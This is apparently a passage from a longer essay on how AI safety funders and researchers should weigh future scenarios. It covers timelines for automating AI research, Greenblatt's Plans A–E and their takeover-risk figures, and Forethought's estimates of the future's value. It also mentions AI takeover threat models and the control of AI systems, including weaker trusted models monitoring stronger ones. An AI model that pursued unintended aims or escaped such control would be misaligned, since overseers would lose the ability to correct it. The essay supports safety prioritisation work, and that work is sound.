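Growth in the field doesn't necessarily give one donor more influence. Suppose a foundation pays for 1 per cent of all AI safety work today. If its money and the field both triple by 2035, it will still pay for 1 per cent. It gains influence from waiting if its money grows faster than everyone else's effort, or if it learns to spend better than others do. Forethought expects governments and other philanthropists to spend more on the problem if they have longer to notice it. It also expects the risk of AI takeover to be lower in later scenarios, which limits how much anyone can reduce that risk.

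Later work could be more effective because of better understanding, even if that work made up a smaller share of the total. The eight to eighteen extra years would bring progress in computer security, mathematics and philosophy, perhaps with help from AI at roughly today's level. Detailed public analysis of some of the ways advanced AI could go wrong has appeared only in the last few years. A funder in 2035 might know that half of today's research programmes were never going to work, and double the effect of her money by putting it all into the other half.

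The most distinctive advantage of waiting is that funders may be able to buy AI labour. Forethought thinks that if automation comes later, takeoff will probably be slower, with AI systems taking longer to go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. During that time, people might have human-level AI researchers that they can keep under control. A foundation may want to hire fifty experienced safety researchers today, but there may not be that many. If an AI system could do the job, the foundation could run as many equally skilled copies as it could pay for, without recruiting or training anyone.

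Early automation would presumably offer some of this too. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research considerably, and safety researchers can use the same systems. But they might lack a long period in which the systems are good enough to do the work and not yet too capable to control.

### Why researchers and funders rank scenarios differently

Forethought suggests that funders focus on later scenarios than experienced researchers should, mainly because money takes time to spend well. If automation comes by the end of 2027, the field will probably be short of people rather than money. New organisations would take too long to set up and new researchers too long to train, so it would be difficult to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully. Someone who could start on an important problem next week would be very valuable. By 2035, funders would have had time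 to expand promising projects gradually, and they might be able to buy AI labour on a large scale.

Money can also be saved for later, unlike working time. A foundation that finds no good grants in 2027 can invest the money and spend it in 2033. A researcher who finds nothing useful to do in 2027 can't save the year, although she could use it to learn something or train others. If the field keeps growing, an investor's share of the total effort may hold steady while a single researcher's share shrinks.

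Forethought bases this judgement on the balance of several arguments and hasn't measured how much risk a researcher or a dollar removes in each scenario. It estimates that avoiding takeover is worth somewhat more in 2035, but considers it plausible that experienced people could remove enough extra risk in an early scenario to make up for the difference. The note dates from January 2026, almost two years before the end of 2027. Nearly half of that time had gone by November, when Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts. The note's advice about early scenarios now applies to even fewer people, mainly those already in place.

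### Greenblatt's plans

Scenarios also differ in how hard people are trying to make AI safe. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts them by political will. Misalignment risk is the danger from AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended. There are five plans, including a Plan E not named in the title. Each plan is what safety-minded people could do with a certain level of support, so each also describes a scenario.

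| Plan | Who is making an effort | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About ten years and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | The company's lead over its rivals, two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside the company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing, so the priority is to raise political will |

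Under Plans C and D, people have too little time to solve the whole problem themselves, so they would try to get AI systems to the point where handing them the remaining work is reasonably safe.

The risk figures in circulation are second-hand. An AI-generated abstract of the post gives a 7 per cent risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will*, by another author, reports that Greenblatt estimates the risk under Plan D at about 45 per cent. According to the abstract, he combines each scenario's probability with the risk in that scenario and concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and that AI companies' staff and leaders are especially important.

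This weights scenarios by probability and remaining risk, rather than by probability and influence. Plan A would then have to be about 6.4 times as likely as Plan D (45 divided by 7) to deserve as much attention. Remaining risk would be a good measure if a given effort removed the same share of the risk in every scenario. If it doesn't, the ranking can change.

### Whether high remaining risk means high tractability

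The amount of risk in a scenario limits how much any effort can reduce it. If the risk under Plan A is 7 per cent, even a perfect solution reduces it by only 7 percentage points. This limit matters to someone deciding where a whole field should concentrate, but much less to a small team that hopes to reduce the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, which it could do under any of the plans.

How much a small team can achieve depends on the shape of the success curve. If each effort removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, it achieves 1.7 times as much under Plan E as under Plan D, and least under Plan A. On a logistic curve, the same effort achieves most under Plan D, because a 55 per cent chance of success is close to the middle, where the curve is steepest. Plan E comes second, with about three-quarters of Plan D's effect, and Plan A comes last, with about a quarter. If safety research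 helps only when someone with power is willing to use it, the same research could achieve most under Plan A, where the risk is lowest.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenblatt gave an example in which the riskier scenario is also the less tractable one. He suggested that in a desperate scenario with very little political will, the available work might reduce the risk of takeover from 50 to 40 per cent. In a scenario where a company could delay for a year, it might reduce the risk from 30 to 5 per cent. On these illustrative numbers, the work removes 25 percentage points of risk in the safer scenario and 10 in the more dangerous one. The safer scenario would therefore deserve more weight unless the dangerous one was at least two and a half times as likely.

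He had come to think such a delay was less likely, and was spending more of his time on desperate scenarios. He also thought the AI safety community had paid too much attention to optimistic scenarios, and defended working on pessimistic ones because "that's where a lot of the risk lives". Reducing a risk from 50 to 5 per cent matters ten times as much as reducing one from 5 to 0.5 per cent. But in his own example, the work reduces the risk in the desperate scenario only from 50 to 40 per cent, so the size of a risk limits how much work can reduce it but doesn't show how much of that reduction is achievable.

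How much an effort achieves depends partly on why the risk is still high. A little effort could reduce the risk a lot if nobody has tried the obvious precautions, but it probably won't if many capable people have already tried to reduce it and failed. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that most of the best safety practices are basic ideas that have been available from the start, and that companies don't adopt them because of competition. If so, an executive who can order her company to adopt these practices can reduce the risk under Plan D much more easily than an outside researcher who proposes another one. This would fit Greenblatt's emphasis on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

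The post's answer is enforcement. By its figures, moving from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the risk of takeover by 38 percentage points, from 45 to 7 per cent. A campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would therefore reduce the overall risk by 0.38 points. If Plan D were 50 per cent likely, a research project that helped only under Plan D would have to lower the risk there by 0.76 points to do as much good. Which is easier depends on how hard it is to make a strong international agreement one percentage point more likely, which the risk figures don't measure.

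## How much is at stake in each scenario

Reductions in takeover risk are directly comparable across Greenblatt's plans only if avoiding AI takeover is worth the same in all of them, and it may not be. Suppose that in one scenario people keep control of AI and can still vote out their governments, while in another a dozen officials use the same AI systems to rule everyone else permanently. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point does much less good in the second scenario, because the future it protects is worse.

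### Avoiding takeover and improving what follows

For any scenario, let S be the chance that people avoid AI takeover and F the expected value of the future if they do. If a future after takeover is worth nothing, the expected value of the scenario is S × F. A project can change S, F or both, and for small changes

change in value ≈ ΔS × F + S × ΔF

where ΔS and ΔF are the changes in S and F. The exact formula has a third term, ΔS × ΔF, which is negligible when both changes are small. Forethought calls the first part takeover impact and the second trajectory impact.

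Because the first part is multiplied by F, work against takeover counts for most where the future would be good once people had avoided takeover. Work on what follows is multiplied by S, so it counts for most where takeover is unlikely. The two can favour opposite scenarios, as in this invented case:

| | Early automation | Late automation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding takeover (S) | 50% | 90% |
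| Value of the future if avoided (F) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gain from one percentage point less takeover risk | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Gain from raising F by 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

If the scenarios are equally likely and the work is equally hard in both, a team working to reduce takeover risk should prepare for early automation, while a team working to prevent coups after takeover has been avoided should prepare for late automation.

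Forethought divides the scenarios similarly. It thinks work on improving futures without takeover has the most influence if automation is more than ten years away, compared with two to ten years for work against takeover. This is mainly because it expects S to be higher then, partly because a slower takeoff would leave more time to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. It is unsure whether people could raise F more in early or late scenarios. It also notes that S might be higher in early scenarios because today's models learn first from human writing and so acquire a detailed understanding of human values, which models built with later methods may lack.

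Some projects raise one factor and lower the other. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Forming it would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would also make the world more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of the future by 5 per cent. If F was 1 beforehand, the expected value would fall from 0.99 to 0.95, although someone who considered only survival would support the plan.

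The formula also assumes that takeover leaves a future worth zero. In a scenario where F is 0.3, avoiding takeover gains only 0.2 if the AI systems that took over would create a future worth 0.1, and more than 0.3 if they would create one with negative value.

### Forethought's estimate for 2027, 2035 and 2045

In the appendix to Forethought's January note, two researchers, Mia and Will, separately estimated F for three dates at which AI research might become fully automated. They assumed that almost all the expected value of the future lies in outcomes close to the best achievable, and that four things have to go right for such an outcome to be likely.

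There must be no extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources. There must be no other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers, that ends or badly damages civilisation. Enough of the people with power must have values that would lead them to a near-best future if they thought carefully. They must also do that thinking, without fixing their values too early or adopting corrupting ideas, and find ways to trade with people who want something else. Each probability is conditional on avoiding takeover and on meeting the conditions above it in the table.

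| | Mia 2027 | Mia 2035 | Mia 2045 | Will 2027 | Will 2035 | Will 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or trade | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published result | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
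| Product of the four factors | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The researchers set a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future once the other four have gone right, to 1 for every date because they had no strong view on how it would vary.

Both researchers give 2035 the highest value. On Mia's published figures, a future without takeover is worth 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29 times as much if automation comes in 2035 as if it comes in 2027. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario therefore does as much good as reducing it by 1.29 percentage points in the 2027 scenario. On Will's figures, the 2027 reduction would have to be 1.54 percentage points. Both comparisons leave out how likely each date is.

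Mia's factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the 0.14 she gives. Forethought divides 0.27 by 0.14 to conclude that a future without takeover is worth 1.93 times as much in 2035 as in 2045. With the corrected product, the ratio is about 1.75, and the order of the three dates stays the same.

Mia's estimates of the risk from concentration of power show how a middle date can be the safest. She considers which country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate all the others. She gives China a 10 per cent chance of this if automation comes in 2027 and 50 per cent if it comes in 2045, and thinks extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time. So the risk from a Chinese lead rises from 5 to 25 percentage points. The chance that the United States gains such a lead falls from 85 to 35 per cent, and the chance of a coup if it does falls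 from 22 to 7 per cent, partly because a slower takeoff gives people more time to resist. So the risk from an American lead falls from about 19 points to 2. In 2035 the two risks add up to about 20 points, less than at either of the other dates.

Forethought says that extreme concentration of power is the main reason for the lower value in 2027. But between 2027 and 2035, the change in that factor raises the value by only 5 per cent for Mia and 8 per cent for Will. The change in good-enough values raises it by 14 and 22 per cent respectively, and the change in reflection and trade by 10 and 21 per cent. This may be partly because both researchers also worry about a world run by perhaps a hundred people, which wouldn't count as extreme concentration but would make it less likely that anyone in charge had good values.

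The 29 and 54 per cent figures depend heavily on the assumption that only near-best futures matter. Suppose a future without takeover that fails one of the four tests is still worth half as much as one that passes them all. Mia's values for 2027 and 2035 then become about 0.61 and 0.64, and the advantage of 2035 shrinks from 29 per cent to about 5 per cent. Someone who thinks any decent human future is worth nearly as much as the best one can largely ignore the differences between the dates.

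The researchers put little trust in the numbers and describe several as "illegible guesses". They had expected late scenarios to have the highest value, because early ones seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds when they considered how much more likely Chinese dominance would be. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They think the main lesson is that people should consider the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

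### Different stakes for Projects A and B

So far, avoiding takeover has been worth the same in every scenario, and the payoffs have been 6, 1 and 0 for Project A and 1, 3 and 1 for Project B. Now suppose avoiding takeover is worth 1.4 times as much in Middle as in Early, and 0.8 times as much in Late.

| | Early | Middle | Late | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
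| Relative value of avoiding takeover | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | |
| Project A | 6 | 1.4 | 0 | 2.36 |
| Project B | 1 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 2.22 |

Project A is still ahead, but its lead has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.14. If the relative value in Middle rises above about 1.58, Project B overtakes it.

Forethought's two researchers, Mia and Will, agree that 2035 has the highest value, but they would fund different projects if the three scenarios stand for 2027, 2035 and 2045. The products of Mia's factors give Project A a score of 2.32 and Project B 2.09. Will's give Project A 2.43 and Project B 2.46, so his preference for Project B is too slight to mean much.

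A funder who makes this adjustment has to check that her impact estimates don't already include it. Suppose she asked her advisers how much good each project would do, and they allowed for the better future in Middle. If she multiplies their answers by 1, 1.4 and 0.8 again, she is in effect using 1, 1.96 and 0.64. Project A then scores 2.58 and Project B 2.84, so she wrongly picks Project B. To avoid this, she can ask the advisers only how many percentage points each project would take off the risk. Levin's shares of important decisions could lead to the same double counting, since people who judge how much a decision matters have probably already considered how good the future could be.

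The stakes can differ far more between scenarios that aren't sorted by date. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether humans, AI systems and even aliens would pursue the same moral aims if they could reflect under good conditions. If they wouldn't, a person can do little to improve the future by her own standards except gain power. If she has a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold, she raises the value of the future by about a millionth of what it would be if she controlled everything. If there is broad convergence, she can achieve the same gain by raising the chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand, as long as the future is worth 10 per cent of the best achievable.

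The essay suggests that a lifetime's work could raise the chance of survival by more than one part in a hundred thousand, so it recommends acting much more on the assumption of convergence. It puts the chance of survival at 80 per cent, which leaves 20 percentage points to gain, so at most 20,000 people could each add one part in a hundred thousand. That is plausible for a small field. But someone who finds convergence very improbable would have to weigh that against the high stakes.

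### Which world gets saved

Estimates like Forethought's give an average value for all futures in which people avoid takeover. But a project to prevent takeover makes a difference only in the futures where takeover would otherwise have happened, and these may be worse than average. Philip Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) makes this point about any event that would reduce the value of human civilisation to roughly zero.

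His example was human violence. Perhaps people will become steadily more peaceful, or perhaps some impulse towards war will always remain. An asteroid is equally likely to hit Earth in both cases, so we should expect a future saved by deflecting one to be about as good as the average. A campaign against nuclear war mostly makes a difference if people are violent by nature, and if they are, later centuries may bring more wars and mass torture. So even someone who expects the future to be good on average should expect a future saved by the campaign to be worse than that. In the extreme case, a violent humanity would do more harm than good, and saving it would be a mistake.

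Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) gives a numerical example. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, and its future is worth 19 per cent of the best achievable. A badly run world has a 38 per cent risk, and its future is worth 1 per cent. The average of the two values is 10 per cent. But catastrophe is 19 times as likely in a badly run world, so 19 of every 20 catastrophes that people could prevent are in badly run worlds. The average value of a saved future is therefore 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 per cent, and preventing a catastrophe does about a fifth as much good as it would if the saved future were worth 10 per cent.

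The gap should be 12 per cent rather than 10, because F is the value of the future given survival, and well-run worlds survive more often.

The calculation assumes that a project removes the same share of the risk in both kinds of world. If it instead reduced the risk by one percentage point in each, the saved futures would be worth 10 per cent on average, because half of them would be well run. If only well-run governments adopted the project's recommendations, the saved futures would be worth 19 per cent. So the weighting rule also applies within a single scenario, and F in the first part of the formula should be an average weighted by how much the project reduces the risk in each kind of world.

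The stakes affect Greenblatt's illustration, where the desperate scenario had to be two and a half times as likely as the safer one to deserve equal weight. A world where almost nobody tried to prevent takeover may also be careless about concentrated power and the treatment of AI systems. If its future is therefore worth half as much as the safer world's, the desperate scenario has to be five times as likely.

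One reader of *Which World Gets Saved* objected that the long-run value of the future depends mostly on general facts, such as the tendency of agents to seek what makes them happy, so a narrow escape is weak evidence about that value. Trammell agreed that this could be right, but thought people should do the analysis before relying on it.

Another reader objected that human nature isn't fixed. A near nuclear war is evidence of how people behave now, but culture, institutions or even changes to human biology could make their descendants much more peaceful. Trammell accepted this as a good argument against putting much weight on his example. The objection is weaker for AI, because if people lock in their institutions and values soon after advanced AI arrives, a badly run world may have little time to improve.

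A third reader pointed out that many catastrophes would be accidents, which aren't evidence of a violent future. Trammell replied that a campaign against nuclear war would still save violent worlds disproportionately if any of its work targeted deliberate attacks. But he conceded that such a campaign might not differ much from deflecting asteroids.

Lukas Gloor wrote in a 2022 comment that he often used this kind of reasoning but wasn't sure it had ever led him to a useful conclusion. He also found something "a bit fishy" in considering only the worlds where one's own contribution is decisive. The weighted average partly addresses this worry. People only have to estimate how much the work lowers the risk in well-run and badly run worlds, which is hard, but they don't have to imagine being the person who saved the world.

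Worlds saved from AI takeover might also be better than average. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* considers the possibility that AI can achieve far more with a given amount of computing power than people now expect. AI would then reach dangerous abilities faster, making takeover more likely, but people who avoided takeover could also create more value with the same computers. MacAskill and Trammell think this argument is weaker than the one about badly run worlds, but they call the matter debatable.

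### Survival or a better future

We can use the same formula to compare the two kinds of work within a single scenario. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts the chance of surviving this century at 80 per cent and the value of the future if people survive at 10 per cent of the best achievable. "Surviving" here means avoiding every catastrophe that would leave the future almost worthless, including extinction and AI takeover.

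Removing all the risk would add 20 percentage points to S, worth 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of the best future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing the risk entirely. In general, the ratio is

(S × (1 − F)) ÷ ((1 − S) × F)

The ratio is above 1 whenever S is greater than F. It is only 1.9 if S is 65 per cent and F is 50 per cent, but 9,801 if S is 99 per cent and F is 1 per cent. When F is 10 per cent, the argument fails only for someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 90 per cent, though it is already weak at 80 per cent, where the ratio is 2.25.

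A funder who takes S from *Better Futures* and F from Forethought's January note would double-count the risk of an engineered pandemic, which lowers S in *Better Futures* and F in the note.

The comparison depends on how MacAskill measures value. A future worth 10 per cent of the best one could still be wonderful by today's standards. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses a rival view, which it calls Dichotomy, that almost every possible future is either nearly worthless or extremely good. If that is right, F is already close to its maximum and survival is almost all that matters.

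One argument for Dichotomy is that a civilisation that gets past some moral threshold will keep improving until it is close to ideal. The essay replies that a permanent dictator might learn what is right and not care. Another argument starts from a restored Earth with a hundred billion happy, free people. Hardly anyone would trade this world for a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better, which suggests that it already has a large share of the possible value. The essay responds that people should be uncertain between moral theories and that groups with different values may divide the world's resources, which would leave many futures somewhere in between.

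The comparison also assumes that F is positive. If the average surviving future contains more suffering than happiness, raising S does harm. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the way people treat animals is a bad sign for how they would treat artificial minds. A reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill's summary of the series, argued that improving the future is therefore a safer aim than surviving. Another replied that reliably good ways to improve it are hard to find. For example, legal rights might protect digital minds from abuse, but such minds could soon outnumber humans and take power from them. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, says in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that they left out futures worse than nothing to keep the argument focused, and that they don't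 consider such futures very unlikely.

MacAskill and Trammell also assume, for simplicity, that nobody can change the chance of surviving later centuries. They think dropping this assumption would strengthen their case, because a world that has just escaped one catastrophe is probably more exposed to the next, which makes the escape less valuable.

The ratio of 36 compares solving each problem completely, so it doesn't show that a year of work on F achieves more than a year of work on S. MacAskill and Trammell guess that improving the future is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these differences roughly cancel out. They also put F's advantage in scale at around 100, which, taken literally, would leave work on F far ahead. Yet they conclude only that the two kinds of work are in the same range of priority, and MacAskill says that doubts about tractability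 stop him from ranking work on F higher. Work on F may be difficult for the same reason it is neglected. Few people have strong views about who should own distant star systems, whereas most want to survive and will support measures that protect them once they see the danger.

Work on F also takes time. AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop as fields, and research on digital minds or the ownership of space has barely begun. MacAskill and Trammell wrote in August 2025 that such work looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away. AGI may be closer than that, according to the November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues.

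## When acting as if one scenario holds gives the right answer

Someone who accepts the November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues might skip the table of scenarios, assume that Early holds and fund whatever works best there. With the original payoffs (6, 1 and 0 for Project A, and 1, 3 and 1 for Project B), she would fund Project A. Project A also has the higher expected impact, so the shortcut gives the right answer here. It can fail in other cases, but there is an exact test for when it works.

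Suppose she selects a scenario X and finds the action that would be best there. A rival action does no better in X but may do better elsewhere. Her action has at least as much expected impact as the rival if

p(X) × (her action's lead in X) ≥ sum over all other scenarios of p(s) × (the rival's lead in s)

The right-hand side is a net loss, because the rival's lead is negative and reduces the total wherever the rival does worse than her action. If her action passes this test against every rival, acting as if X holds gives the right answer.

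If X is Early, Project A leads Project B by 5, so the left-hand side is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Project B leads by 2 in Middle and 1 in Late, so the right-hand side is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. Project A passes by 0.4, the difference between the two projects' expected impacts, 2.2 and 1.8.

If she acts as if Middle holds because it is the most probable scenario, she funds Project B, and the test fails. Project B's lead in Middle is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Project A's lead in Early is worth 1.5 and Project B's lead in Late is worth 0.3, so funding Project B loses a net 1.2 across those two scenarios, which is more than the 0.8 it gains in Middle.

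The funder doesn't need a precise probability for Early. As long as the probabilities of Middle and Late stay in the ratio of 4 to 3, Project A passes whenever the probability of Early is at least 11/46, or about 24 per cent. A funder who puts Early at 25 per cent should therefore choose the same project as one who puts it at 90 per cent. But this holds only for these two projects, and a third that did fairly well in all three scenarios could beat Project A.

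The loss in other scenarios also depends on how much work can wait. If Early doesn't happen, a funder who prepared for it can turn to longer projects afterwards. She may even find them easier to staff because, as Forethought points out, direct work on short timelines builds a research community that could move on to other problems. But Forethought adds that postponing work meant for long timelines can have a downside. A field that needs fifteen years to mature will be less useful in 2042 if nobody starts it until 2030.

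### Cases that need little arithmetic

If the choice of action makes no difference outside X, the right-hand side is zero and the test holds however improbable X is. A card player who will lose unless the next card is an ace should play as if it is an ace. The actions can still be useful in the other scenarios, as long as they are all equally useful there.

Real scenarios are rarely that hopeless, but they can come close. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) is a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. In it, a security expert called Coral discusses a project with million-to-one odds against success. Good advice might improve the odds to 200,000 to one, raising the chance of success from 0.0001 to 0.0005 per cent. She would rather help a project whose chance could rise from 15 to 30 per cent.

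Suppose the near-hopeless case is 99 per cent likely and the promising one 1 per cent likely. The same effort then raises the overall chance of success by about 0.0004 percentage points through the near-hopeless case and 0.15 points through the promising one. The promising case deserves nearly 400 times as much weight, so ignoring the other one is harmless.

Acting as if one scenario holds is also safe if the same action is best in all of them. The funder will choose that action whichever scenario she assumes, so even a very inaccurate forecast does no harm. Project B doesn't meet this condition, because although it helps in every scenario, Project A is better in Early.

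An action's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best action available there. Project A's regret is 0 in Early, 2 in Middle and 1 in Late. Clark's "no regret" actions, which help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040, can still have regret in this sense if another action would help more.

A funder with many possible projects can use regrets to quickly check whether the best project in X is also the best overall. A project's regret in a scenario is how far it falls short of the best option there. She multiplies the project's regret in each scenario other than X by that scenario's probability and adds up the results. If the total is no more than the probability of X times the project's lead over its closest competitor in X, no other project has a higher expected value, because no rival can outperform it in any other scenario by more than its regret there.

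A project can fail this check and still be the right choice. Suppose two projects replace Project B, one with payoffs of 1, 3 and 0 and the other with 1, 0 and 3. Project A's weighted regrets are then 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.7, more than its weighted lead of 1.5. But Project A still has the highest expected impact, at 2.2 against 1.5 and 1.2, because neither of the other projects does well in both Middle and Late.

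In some problems, the most probable scenario is always the right one to act on. Oppenheim and Verghese (2010) explain in *Hypothesis Testing* that, without further evidence, choosing the more probable of two hypotheses gives the smallest chance of error. This works because every correct guess is worth the same and every wrong guess is equally bad.

AI projects have unequal payoffs, so probability alone is a poor guide to which one to fund. If each project worked in only one scenario, its expected impact would be that scenario's probability times the project's payoff there, and the funder could choose the scenario with the highest leverage weight and fund the project designed for it. But Projects A and B both achieve something outside their best scenario, so a funder who chooses this way can pick the wrong project.

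### How the division into scenarios changes the answer

Suppose the funder splits Early into two equally likely halves with the same payoffs, perhaps to plan year by year.

| | Early, first half | Early, second half | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Best available payoff | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Probability × payoff | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Before the split, Early had the largest product, 1.8. Now Middle does, so a funder who acts on the top scenario switches from Project A to Project B, although nothing about AI or the projects has changed. Project A's expected impact is still 0.15 × 6 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, and Project B's is still 1.8. Early's total leverage weight is also unchanged, since its two halves have 27 per cent each, which add up to the original 55 allowing for rounding.

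Ord's *broad timelines* gives a real example, Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will match the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. The most likely single year was 2028, which falls in the current US presidential term. But the forecast gave that whole term only 28 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the next term, 13 per cent for the one after that and 24 per cent for later ones. Whether someone would try to influence the current administration or wait for the next one would therefore depend on whether they planned for the most likely year or the most likely term.

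Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved earlier since then, but any forecast spread over many years can have this problem. Ord thinks it would be a mistake to act as if the most likely term were correct. People who did so would not hedge against an early arrival or take advantage of a late one.

Selecting the scenario with the most influence, regardless of probability, can also go wrong because the more finely the funder divides the future, the more likely she is to find some narrow scenario in which an unusual project would have a very large impact. A project with an impact of 50 in a scenario with a probability of 1 per cent, and no impact otherwise, has an expected impact of only 0.5. If she acts as if that scenario holds, she will still prefer that project to Project A.

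Moral philosophers have found the same weakness in a rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Gustafsson describes the rule, which its critics call "My Favourite Theory", as following whichever theory you have most credence in. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* gives the example of someone choosing between meat and salad. She has 60 per cent credence in consequentialism (the view that only consequences matter), which favours the meat, and 40 per cent in another theory, which favours the salad. Then she realises that consequentialism comes in two versions and gives each of them 30 per cent. The other theory is now her favourite, so the rule requires her to eat the salad.

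Merging all scenarios that have the same best project doesn't always solve the funder's problem, because she still looks only at the best payoff in each scenario and ignores how well the other projects do there. With the original payoffs, merging would work. Early would still have a product of 1.8, and Middle and Late together would have 1.5, so she would correctly choose Project A. But if Project B had a payoff of 5 in Early instead of 1, the products would be the same and she would still choose Project A, even though its expected impact would be 2.2 and Project B's would be 3.0.

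### Conditioning on impact

In May 2023, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum advised planners to weight scenarios by impact instead of conditioning on it. Conditioning on a scenario means reasoning as if it were certain. Planners often condition on being able to make a difference, because more effort seems pointless if success is guaranteed or impossible. The post calls this half right and recommends estimating separately how plausible each scenario is and how much one could change it, then combining the two estimates.

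Its example is society's appetite for AI regulation, on a scale from 0 to 10. If there is too little appetite, any law that passes will be too weak, and if there is plenty, good laws will pass without extra help. Low values are more plausible than high ones. One way to write this down is

probability density at x = (10 − x) ÷ 50

chance of success at x = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.5 × (x − 5)))

The density falls in a straight line from 0 to 10. The second formula is a success curve centred on 5, giving an 18 per cent chance of success at 4, 50 per cent at 5 and 82 per cent at 6. A little extra effort achieves most at 5, where the curve is steepest, and less at 4 and 6, where its effect is equal. Multiplying the density by the steepness of the curve gives the weighted impact at each point.

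| Appetite for regulation | Probability | Share of total impact |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 64% | 24% |
| 4 to 6 | 20% | 64% |
| Above 6 | 16% | 12% |

Someone who conditions on having the most influence plans for a value of exactly 5. The weighted impact peaks slightly lower, at about 4.8, and a value of 4 should get one and a half times as much weight as a value of 6. The post gives a peak of about 4.6, which doesn't follow from these formulas. A gentler curve, with 1 in place of 1.5, would peak there, but then less than half of the impact would lie between 4 and 6. The post's figure is two-thirds, close to the 64 per cent in the table.

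The shift in the peak is small, so a planner who aimed at 5 would probably act much like one who aimed at 4.8. Conditioning does more harm when a planner judges how good her plan is. The range from 4 to 6 contains most of the impact but has a probability of only 20 per cent. If her plan works only in that range and she forgets to multiply by 0.2, she will think it is five times as good as it is.

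That matters when she has other uses for her time or money. In the post's example, a card player values a win at $100 and resigning early at $1. She should resign once her chance of winning falls below 1 per cent, but a player who conditions on winning never will. A researcher who conditions on the one scenario where her plan succeeds might spend all her savings on it without considering how unlikely it is to help.

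She may also be wrong about which scenarios are hopeless. If she has been working on a promising scenario that is 5 per cent likely, and another that is 10 per cent likely becomes equally promising, she should probably switch to that one. She is more likely to notice the change if she has kept track of scenarios that seemed irrelevant.

### Playing to outs

Some people think AI takeover is so likely that almost nothing they do will matter. In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued that humanity should at least "die with dignity". He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling tiny odds would count as much as doubling moderate odds.

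In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish agreed that people should maximise those odds but found the slogan depressing. He preferred "playing to your outs", a phrase used by players of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind will usually lose if she tries to limit the damage, so she plans for the cards that could still save her, however unlikely she is to draw them.

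Yudkowsky had already warned that this reasoning can go wrong when people meet an unpleasant fact, reason that they are doomed if it is true, and decide they might as well assume it is false. He calls such assumptions "comfortable improbabilities". In MIRI's dialogue, a character called Amber says she does this whenever her victory looks unlikely enough. Coral replies that she could perhaps imagine someone doing it once in a lifetime, but that doing it more than once is "sheer madness".

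Coral objects that the assumptions multiply. Suppose a researcher assumes that today's safety techniques will work on far more capable systems, that every leading company will adopt them, and that governments will stop anyone who doesn't. If each assumption has a 30 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, she is planning for a world that is 30 per cent likely after the first assumption, 9 per cent after the second and 2.7 per cent after the third. To be as good a bet as a plan that needs none of these assumptions, a plan that needs all three must achieve about 37 times as much when they hold as the other plan achieves on average.

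The assumptions may not be independent. If companies tend to adopt techniques that work, and governments tend to enforce what most companies already do, the probability that all three are true could be much higher than 2.7 per cent. But it could never exceed 30 per cent, and someone who adds assumptions one at a time may not be keeping track of the combined probability.

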